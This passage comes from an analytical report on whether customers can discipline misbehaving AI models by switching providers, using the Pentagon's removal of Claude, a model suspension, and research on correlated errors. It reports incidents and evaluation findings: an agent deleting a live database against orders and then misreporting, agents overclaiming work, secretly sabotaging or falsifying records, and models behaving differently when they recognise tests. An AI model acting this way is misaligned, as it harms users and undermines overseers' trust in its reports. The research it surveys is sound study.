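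The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms that depend on an outside technology service for a critical function to identify alternatives and keep a documented, tested exit plan. A bank may therefore have done much of the preparation for switching before any model misbehaves. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, for example by requiring portable data and models and clear prices. Even with those terms in its contract, an agency still has to find out whether another model can do the work.

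## What happened when customers had to replace a model

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's Claude quickly. It had signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and at the start of 2026 Claude was the only AI model in use on its classified networks. By October, one of the Pentagon's main contractors said Claude was gone. This is probably the best-documented case of a large deployer dropping a model. The two sides disagreed about contract terms, so the case is better evidence of what replacing a model involves than of how deployers respond to misbehaviour.

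### The Pentagon's threat

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was prepared to loosen its terms but insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire with no human involvement. In February 2026, after months of talks, a senior official said the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

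Officials argued that the limits left large grey areas, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Anthropic's side argued that surveillance law predates AI, which could get far more out of the social media posts and gun permits that the government can already collect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said the limits had never stopped the military from doing its work.

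The officials openly admitted that a break would hurt. The official who first raised the possibility conceded that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* expected Claude to be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" for it. Another, in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, said that the Pentagon was still talking only because "we need them and we need them now." Anthropic's negotiators could read in the press that switching would be hard and the substitutes were worse, which should have made the threat harder to believe.

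On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, or force it to supply Claude without its safeguards. To do the latter, he would invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept particular contracts. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Claude was both too risky to keep and too useful to lose.

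Losing the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been only 1.4 percent of the company's annual revenue of $14 billion. The supply-chain label was far more serious, because companies that work with the military would have to certify that they didn't use Claude in their own workflows. The retailer can move its refund desk to another model, but like nearly every other deployer, it can't make other companies drop the old one.

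Anthropic kept both limits. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and the Pentagon made it formal in early March, with six months to phase Claude out. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to put its own models on the classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* OpenAI initially accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The Pentagon therefore ended up with a restriction much like one it had refused to accept from Anthropic. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) nevertheless think the new deals give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

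### Minutes, months or a year and a half

People who knew the Pentagon's systems disagreed widely about how long it would take to replace Claude. A person close to Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude, told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, was much more pessimistic in a 19 March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times.

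| Source | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Installing another model on a classified network | Minutes |
| A contractor quoted by Reuters | Recertifying systems that run on Anthropic's products | Months |
| Saunders, quoted by Reuters | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one | 12 to 18 months |
| The Pentagon's order | Phasing out Claude | 6 months |
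| What officials and Palantir later reported | Designation to completed replacement | About 7 months |

The first three rows give times for different steps. Installing the new model is the quick step. Somebody then has to reconnect each piece of software that used the old model and get security approval for the result. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

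The move still took much less time than Saunders expected. One likely reason is that his figure was for replacing a whole system, while the Pentagon could often keep the system and change only the model. Lauren Kahn also described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an autonomous agent. A chatbot like that should be easier to replace than the retailer's refund agent, which can move money. The Pentagon may also have rushed some of the certification, though this is unclear from the public accounts.

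Some of the government's own staff also resisted the switch. Reuters found officials who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and developers who didn't want to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this." Some staff who stopped using Claude went back to querying data by hand in Excel.

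A provider that hears about this has some reason to wait. Managers usually make the threats, but the people who have to carry them out may like the model and hope the dispute will pass. In the retailer's case, the purchasing department could threaten to leave while the support team quietly tells the provider's engineers it wants to stay.

The military also kept using Claude after the blacklisting, sources told Reuters, which had earlier reported that Claude was used in operations during the conflict with Iran. A gradual exit is tolerable in a dispute about contract terms, because the model still works as well as it did before. It would be a poor way to leave a model that had been deceiving its users, because the Pentagon would have had to keep relying on it for seven months or do without a model on its classified networks until a substitute was ready.

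### How well the replacements worked

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said the move was about 90 percent complete by 10 September, about a week after the deadline. He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

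Accounts differ on the most important system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago." On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was far from clear the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. But those reports are from March, when the phase-out had barely begun, so they aren't much evidence against what Michael said six months later.

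Part of the disagreement may be about what it means to remove Claude. According to Reuters, Maven used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Palantir could have stopped sending requests to Claude long before it finished rebuilding them, so two different dates for Claude's removal could both be correct.

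The claim that nothing got worse is hard to check. Any tests of Maven before and after the change are presumably classified, and both men who vouch for the result have a stake in it. Michael was defending his own decision, and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models, which he said in the same interview has been driving its commercial growth.

Users' opinions of the replacements conflict too. In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them." Both could be right about the models they knew, since AI companies release new ones every few months. The users Michael described may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude that was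 already old when Maven dropped it.

One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it was worth four hours on government systems. The difference probably has more to do with the software than with the models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, gave the official no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to email. A deployer that judged its substitute model by such complaints could easily blame the model for the software's limits.

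According to Sankar, by October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers could choose among them. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had no spare model on its classified networks when it made its threat, but it acquired several while carrying it out, so following through on another threat to drop a provider should be much less disruptive.

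### What the threat achieved

Anthropic challenged the security designation in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in its favour in the summer and called the Pentagon's actions retaliatory. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the designation was a pretext for punishing Anthropic for its public positions (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

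The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This part of the dispute is closest to misbehaviour, because a model that stopped halfway through an operation would be acting against its deployer's instructions, even if its provider had intended the limit. But the judges were discussing a possibility, and none of the published accounts describes Claude doing this.

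The Pentagon carried out its threat even though its own officials had said that doing so would be painful, so high switching costs don't prove that a deployer is bluffing. It was also negotiating with three other AI companies, and Axios noted that its treatment of Anthropic would set the tone for those talks. The former officials also describe the designation as a warning to other contractors. This resembles the chain store that fights one competitor to deter the rest. It is hard to tell whether the warning influenced the other AI companies, because an official said before Hegseth's deadline that one of them had already accepted "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

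Anthropic kept both limits despite the threat and the losses that followed. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of the contract, though it was suing over those losses and so had reason to estimate them high. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted by changing suppliers. A single case can't show how providers usually respond, and this one may be unusual because Anthropic had defended its limits in public. A company might give way much sooner over a defect that embarrassed it.

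### Fable 5 disappears for three weeks

In the other forced replacement of 2026, deployers had at most a few hours' notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received an export-control order that barred it from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

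The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Given their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that some observers saw the order as more punishment for the Pentagon dispute, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was.

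Whoever was right, the suspension is useful mainly as an unplanned test of fallbacks, because no customer had decided to leave and the order had nothing to do with Fable 5 deceiving the companies that used it. Companies handled the suspension in quite different ways.

Customers could not keep access to the model by buying it from a second seller. Amazon's cloud business withdrew it at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of Amazon's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The cloud companies' customers also waited slightly longer than Anthropic's own customers to get it back.

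GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, and told users that the other Claude models still worked. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, automatically moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026) explains in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that Cosmic's rule is to use the best available model from the same provider. He says that customers had no downtime and paid no more, since Opus 4.8 is cheaper, but his post is also an advertisement for Cosmic.

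That rule makes sense when one model disappears, because the request format stays the same and the deployer already has a contract with the provider. It would have been useless if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, as the Pentagon's designation did. A deployer leaving a deceptive model also might not want a closely related model from the same company to take over automatically.

Netlify, which hosts websites and runs a gateway, apparently had no automatic substitute for Fable 5. Requests for the model failed, according to a copy of Netlify's status notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved after two days, although the model didn't come back for another 16 days.

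In *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, a user called Paul_Harker described choosing Fable 5 in the code editor Cursor and getting Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model. When he asked why, the agent replied that it was because he had attached a file with "Fable" in its name. A reply on Cursor's forum explained that the file name was a coincidence. Fable 5 was unavailable, so Cursor had sent the request to another model without displaying a message. The fallback gave him an answer, but the menu named the wrong model and the substitute gave a false reason for the switch. A user who trusted the menu would have blamed Fable 5 for that false explanation.

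### Why three days of use makes a weak test

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, pointed out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate damage. Until Fable 5 came out that Tuesday, Opus 4.8 had been the most capable Claude model on general sale. Most customers could return to the model they had used the week before, and they already had prompts and tests for it. No customer had spent years adapting Fable 5 to details of its business, such as the exceptions in a refund policy.

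Many companies hadn't started using Fable 5. GitHub was rolling it out gradually in Copilot and left it off for business customers until an administrator turned it on. Anthropic also insisted on keeping Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, whereas nothing was kept for Copilot's other Claude models. On 11 June, the day before the suspension, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of this rule, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026). For a company with similar worries about data retention, going back to Opus 4.8 was an improvement in that respect.

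On another gateway, Fable 5 reached 22 percent of Opus 4.8's request volume within four days of its release, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). Opus 4.8 was still handling more than four-fifths of the requests that went to either model. Fable 5 grew quickly, but few of its users can have become dependent on it in that time.

We also can't tell from the suspension how hard it would have been for customers to move to a rival, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A much better test would be a case where customers suddenly lost every model from one large provider after a year of heavy use.

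When Fable 5 came back, some customers kept using the model that had replaced it. Cosmic left the agents it had switched to Opus 4.8 on that model unless their owners changed the setting. In July, among companies that use the payment firm Ramp, Opus 4.8 took 28.0 percent of spending on Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 took 8.3 percent, and Fable 5 came third. Willison thinks this supports the idea that Fable 5's price put people off. Its ranking may also partly reflect customers who never changed a setting back and the new safeguards, which drew complaints from some users, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

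### When a model did misbehave

There are far fewer public examples of a deployer catching its model in a deception and moving to a rival, as the optimistic argument predicts. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because a retailer that switches models by editing a rule in its router has no reason to announce it. Most of the deception cases that did become public ended without a move to a rival.

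On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted a series of antisemitic messages on X, the social network that xAI owns. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. xAI both made and deployed the model, so it was never going to switch to a rival. It removed the faulty instructions and kept Grok running. But several US government agencies were then deciding whether to buy Grok, and they could have penalised xAI while losing almost nothing themselves.

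Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, had dropped xAI from a planned offer after the posts, and that the White House had then pressed for xAI's return. In late September the GSA announced that federal agencies could get Grok for 42 cents each. The visible penalty for xAI was a delay of some weeks compared with its main rivals.

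In January 2026 Grok was in trouble again, this time for producing sexualised pictures of real women and children. Users on X had asked for the pictures, so this was more a failure of safeguards than disobedience. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, but within days Hegseth announced that it would run on the Pentagon's networks. By late February xAI had a contract for classified use. On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

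Over the same months, the Pentagon was removing Claude, whose provider restricted what the military could do with it, and expanding its use of Grok, which had a notorious public record. Officials may have reasoned, plausibly, that Grok would behave differently with other instructions and away from X. Even so, the episode suggests that the Pentagon cared much more about a provider's terms of use than about how a model had behaved for somebody else.

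The clearest case of a model acting against its user's instructions involved Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with it. After he told it to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. It had also filled a database with invented people. Lemkin publicly asked how anyone could use such a tool for real work.

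Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company responded by changing the harness. It began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. Replit kept using Anthropic's Claude models, on which its agent relied heavily, and Lemkin kept building applications with Replit. By September 2025, Replit's annualised revenue was about $150 million, up from less than $3 million roughly a year earlier. Fast growth can hide many departures, but customers clearly did not leave en masse.

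Replit's choice was reasonable. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whichever model it runs on, and the fix took much less work than switching models would have. But the company that trained the model faced no obvious penalty.

Amazon reacted similarly to an incident with Kiro, its own programming agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate part of a live system in December 2025, which interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed that account, saying the cause was human error because an engineer's access rights were too broad. It kept Kiro but began requiring a second person to review such changes.

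Sometimes a company drops its AI agent altogether, as Who Gives A Crap did with its support agent. People can often take over customer support at short notice, so they are a substitute even though they don't appear on any list of connected models. Dropping the agent is a stronger response than switching models, and the company doesn't have to find out whether a rival's model would have done the same.

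In one case, customers left the deployer rather than the model's maker. In April 2025, Cursor's support bot wrongly told users that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Some users announced that they were cancelling before Cursor could correct the mistake. Cursor apologised and began labelling AI-written support emails. The cancellations gave Cursor a good reason to supervise its bot more closely, but the maker of whichever model wrote the emails probably lost almost nothing.

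## Whether the substitute would misbehave too

The retailer's earlier figures are based on the assumption that the substitute would do $10,000 of harm a month, compared with $60,000 for the incumbent. But AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the retailer could pay to switch and find just as many false confirmations in the next audit.

### When both models have the fault

If each of two models has a 10 percent chance of having any given fault on a list of 1,000, such as confirming refunds that have failed, the incumbent has about 100 of them. If the models' faults are independent, the substitute shares about 10 of those 100, so switching gets rid of the other 90. If the substitute instead has a 60 percent chance of having each fault that the incumbent has, switching gets rid of only about 40.

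The substitute has about 100 faults either way, so its overall record looks the same. But the retailer is thinking of leaving because of a fault it has already found in the incumbent. It needs to know how likely the substitute is to share that fault, and it can't learn that from the overall figure of 10 percent.

Suppose the fault costs the retailer $60,000 a month and a model without the fault does no harm. As before, the substitute is otherwise worth $20,000 a month less, and switching costs $100,000. The table shows the average result.

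| | Independent faults | 60 percent chance of the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the substitute, per month | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| Harm avoided, per month | $54,000 | $24,000 |
| Gain after the $20,000 loss, per month | $34,000 | $4,000 |
| Gain over a year | $408,000 | $48,000 |
| Gain after paying for the move | $308,000 | −$52,000 |

If the substitute has a 60 percent chance of the same fault, even the best-prepared retailer, which could switch for $50,000, would lose $2,000 by switching. At a switching cost of $100,000, switching saves money only if that chance is below about 53 percent.

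### Why rivals' models may share faults

The large AI companies all train their models on much of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this is one reason GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar forecasting errors. Another is that companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, which may push all the models towards the same kind of helpful reply.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies may also distil their models from a common source, training them on another model's output, and that they test against the same benchmarks. A model trained for customer service on another model's cheerful confirmations could learn to confirm everything. If none of the usual benchmarks measured that habit, the model's maker might not notice it.

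Similar training methods could produce the same fault without any copying. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents overstate their work because training often rewards the appearance of success. If a grading program reads only the agent's last message, a false report of a refund scores as well as a true one, and an honest admission of failure may score lower. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

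Decades ago, Knight and Leveson had people write the same program independently, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to the programmers reading ambiguous instructions in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models and traced the failures to a few recurring kinds of bug. A retailer that gives every model it tries the same vague refund policy could get the same mistakes from all of them.

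### Shared mistakes on test questions

Many measurements of shared error come from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from 71 models on 14,042 questions (the Helm leaderboard) and 349 models on 12,032 questions (a Hugging Face leaderboard). For each pair of models, the paper measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average on Helm was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

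After Kim and colleagues allowed for other factors, models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. A Google model and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the roughly 3,000 questions they both missed. Agreement that close is hard to explain without some common origin, but Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

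Two accurate models will be right together on most questions, so a simple count of agreement makes them look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so chance agreement is 82 percent. If each is wrong on 60 percent of the questions the other misses, they are both right or both wrong on 92 percent. That is 10 points above chance out of a possible 18, so the measure is 10/18, or about 0.56. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

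Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is awkward for deployers, who would normally want one of the best models as a substitute.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, extended this work to recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer from each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that one errs when the other does is

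p + ρ × (1 − p).

With p at 10 percent and ρ at 0.56, this comes to about 60 percent, the figure in the retailer's bad case.

Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as among three of Google's models. The errors of small open-weight models were barely correlated with those of the strongest models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A deployer could therefore find a substitute that makes quite different errors, but it would make many more of them.

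Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such figures show. Models may fail together because some questions are hard. When the researchers allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model got wrong because of a shared blind spot would count as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to have almost no unusual agreement, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

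This dispute matters less to the retailer than to researchers. If both models invent refunds, switching is useless, whether they do it because a failed payment is hard to recognise or because they learned the habit from the same web pages. The cause does affect what else the retailer could try. If failed payments are hard to recognise, clearer messages from the payment system would help.

Some of the most striking figures also deserve less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 yes-or-no questions, with error measured as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who always answered about 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make a related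 criticism of research on models' open-ended writing. Much of the similarity that research found comes from the models answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for that.

Even the sounder results are indirect evidence about misbehaviour. Getting a chemistry question wrong isn't deception, and a developer could change how a model reports a failed refund without changing what the model knows about chemistry.

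### Comparing misbehaviour across providers

The research on overstated work is much closer to the retailer's problem. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models from seven companies to review sets of files, then checked the logs for what they had read. In 68 percent of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It then usually misled the user, either by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, so switching among these models would not eliminate the fault.

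Switching could still reduce misleading reports a good deal. Luna misled the user in 75 percent of all its runs, including complete reviews, while Opus 5 did so in 36 percent. At those rates, a company that moved from Luna to Opus 5 would get about half as many misleading reports. The tasks were long and demanding, though, so the rates are probably much higher than they would be at a refund desk.

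A company's average can hide differences between its models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 13 scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misconduct, such as claiming to have finished an impossible programming task, and ran each one 100 times. On average, the two companies' models misbehaved at almost the same rate. But OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of misconduct, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on did noticeably worse. Results also varied widely between scenarios. OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios against its own smaller models, which may have made Anthropic's models look better by comparison.

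Anthropic's tests in the same exercise covered other conduct. o3 again did well, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with abuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). All these models are old now, but a deployer that chose between companies by their average results would have missed most of what the exercise found.

Anthropic later released Petri, a tool in which an AI model acts out scenarios with the model under test and other models score the conversations. In October 2025, Anthropic used it to audit 14 models. On a scale from 0 to 1 for deceiving the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.01 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of the 14, scored about 0.07.

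Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model in 362 conversations across 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misreporting them. By these scores, a deployer would have gained by switching from Grok 4 to either of the other two, but little by switching between those two. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such rankings, but it used judges from three companies, including its own, and has since handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs.

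The differences are largest in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which describes several simulations:

- A founder who is closing his company asks an agent to alter records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to him.
- An agent at an AI lab objects to an experiment and has a chance to sabotage it secretly.
- A model has to label whether another model followed instructions, and the prompt warns that an honest label will train future models not to refuse.

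| Model | Altered the records (of 20 runs) | Secret sabotage (of 20 runs) | False labels (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 11 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 1 | 14.4 |

The 13 models in the fraud simulation altered records in 46 percent of runs on average, but few had rates close to that. A company worried about its records would benefit from replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.8, though one that uses models to grade other models might prefer the opposite switch. A company may not need to change providers, since Google's three models altered the records in 0, 6 and 13 of their 20 runs.

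Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, caution against using these results as a ranking. They looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, with only 20 runs per model. The labelling test used a Claude model's moral refusals, which other Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. Altering the records is also closer to obeying too readily than to deceiving the person giving the orders. But the difference between 0 out of 20 and 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

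Even within one line of work, the best substitute can depend on which kind of misbehavior the customer wants to avoid. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software development, with separate tasks for what it calls active and passive deception. The overall rates were 50 percent for active deception and 64 percent for passive. GPT-5.5's rates were 2.5 percent for active and 44.2 percent for passive, while Claude Opus 4.8's were 3.3 percent and zero. In these tasks, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 would eliminate passive deception but would not reduce active deception.

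### What the retailer can learn before it moves

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring models' behaviour to judge whether they will fail differently; the number of providers is a poor guide. The retailer can start with known incidents. If it recreates 50 conversations in which the incumbent confirmed a refund that had failed, and the substitute does the same in 30 of them, it has a direct estimate of 60 percent for the chance of the same fault.

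The retailer should rerun the incumbent on those conversations too, because a model can respond differently each time. If the incumbent repeats its mistake in only 33 of the 50, the substitute is hardly any better.

The retailer does much better if it tests the substitute before moving. Suppose a test detects the fault 90 percent of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the substitute has a 60 percent chance of the fault, it will fail the test 54 percent of the time, and the retailer can avoid the cost of moving. If it passes, its chance of having the fault drops to 13 percent. Moving would then leave the retailer about $286,000 better off after a year, on average, whereas moving without testing would leave it $52,000 worse off.

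A retailer whose first substitute fails can test another, but if the fault has a shared cause, the second may have it too. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems assessed 32 difficult medical cases. All seven failed on 11 of them, usually in the same way.

Old incidents can reveal only the incumbent's faults. To find the substitute's own faults, the retailer has to try it on ordinary work, and a short trial can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that appears once in 2,000 conversations has a 78 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of 500. After a switch, at 500 conversations a week, it would appear about 13 times in the first year.

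A model may have many such faults, and a trial gives some indication of how many it missed. A rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next conversation will contain a kind of fault not seen in the trial. The rule divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations in the trial. If four kinds each appear once in 500 conversations, the chance is about 0.8 percent, which amounts to about four conversations in the first week.

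The result depends on what counts as a kind of fault. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as different kinds if preventing one would not catch the other. By that rule, a false refund confirmation and an invented case number would probably be different kinds.

Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic made its Petri scenarios more realistic, which roughly halved the signs that Claude models had recognised them as tests. A retailer has an advantage in making realistic tests because it can base them on real conversations.

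Staff who are used to the incumbent's mistakes may miss the substitute's. Suppose the incumbent writes 20 false confirmations a month, and staff catch 16 because they know it goes wrong when a shopper has paid with two cards. The substitute writes only 12, but it goes wrong on gift cards, which staff don't expect, so they catch only 5. Shoppers would then receive 7 false confirmations a month instead of 4.

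Good models can have different weaknesses. In another of OpenAI's tests, models played a maths tutor who wasn't allowed to give away answers. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to resist appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a request to help a blind student, but was more likely to give in when the user claimed that a technical glitch required direct answers. o3 showed the opposite pattern. After switching from one to the other, staff would have had to learn to watch for a different kind of request.

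Switching models can also make automatic checks less useful. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, it falsely claimed a complete review 59 percent of the time and admitted the gap in every other case. Grok 4.6 made the false claim 10 percent of the time, but in another 66 percent of cases it didn't mention the unread files. A company with a check for Opus 5's false claims would get far fewer alarms after moving to Grok 4.6, even though more of the incomplete reviews would be misleading.

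## Whether the threat changes how providers and models behave

Suppose the retailer finds a substitute that passes its tests and that it could move to at a profit. Its threat to leave is now credible, but the threat may still change nothing. A provider or model that weighs the consequences will hold back from misbehaving only when

[P(dropped if it misbehaves) − P(dropped if it behaves)] × L > G.

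L is what a provider or model loses if the customer drops it, and G is what it gains by misbehaving. For a provider, G is mostly the money it saves by not finding and fixing a fault.

The chance of being dropped after misbehaving already includes the chance that the customer notices. If the retailer has a 75 percent chance of catching the false confirmations, and an 80 percent chance of leaving if it does, the chance of being dropped is 60 percent. If the account is worth $100,000 to the provider, ignoring the fault costs it $60,000 on average, so it should be willing to pay $50,000 for a repair.

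Suppose that the retailer's router also moves the work whenever a rival is cheaper, which happens half the time. The provider then loses the account in those cases however well its model behaves. In the other half, misbehaviour creates a 60 percent chance of losing it. Misbehaving therefore raises the overall chance of losing the account from 50 to 80 percent, an increase of only 30 points. The expected penalty falls to $30,000, so the $50,000 repair now costs more than it saves.

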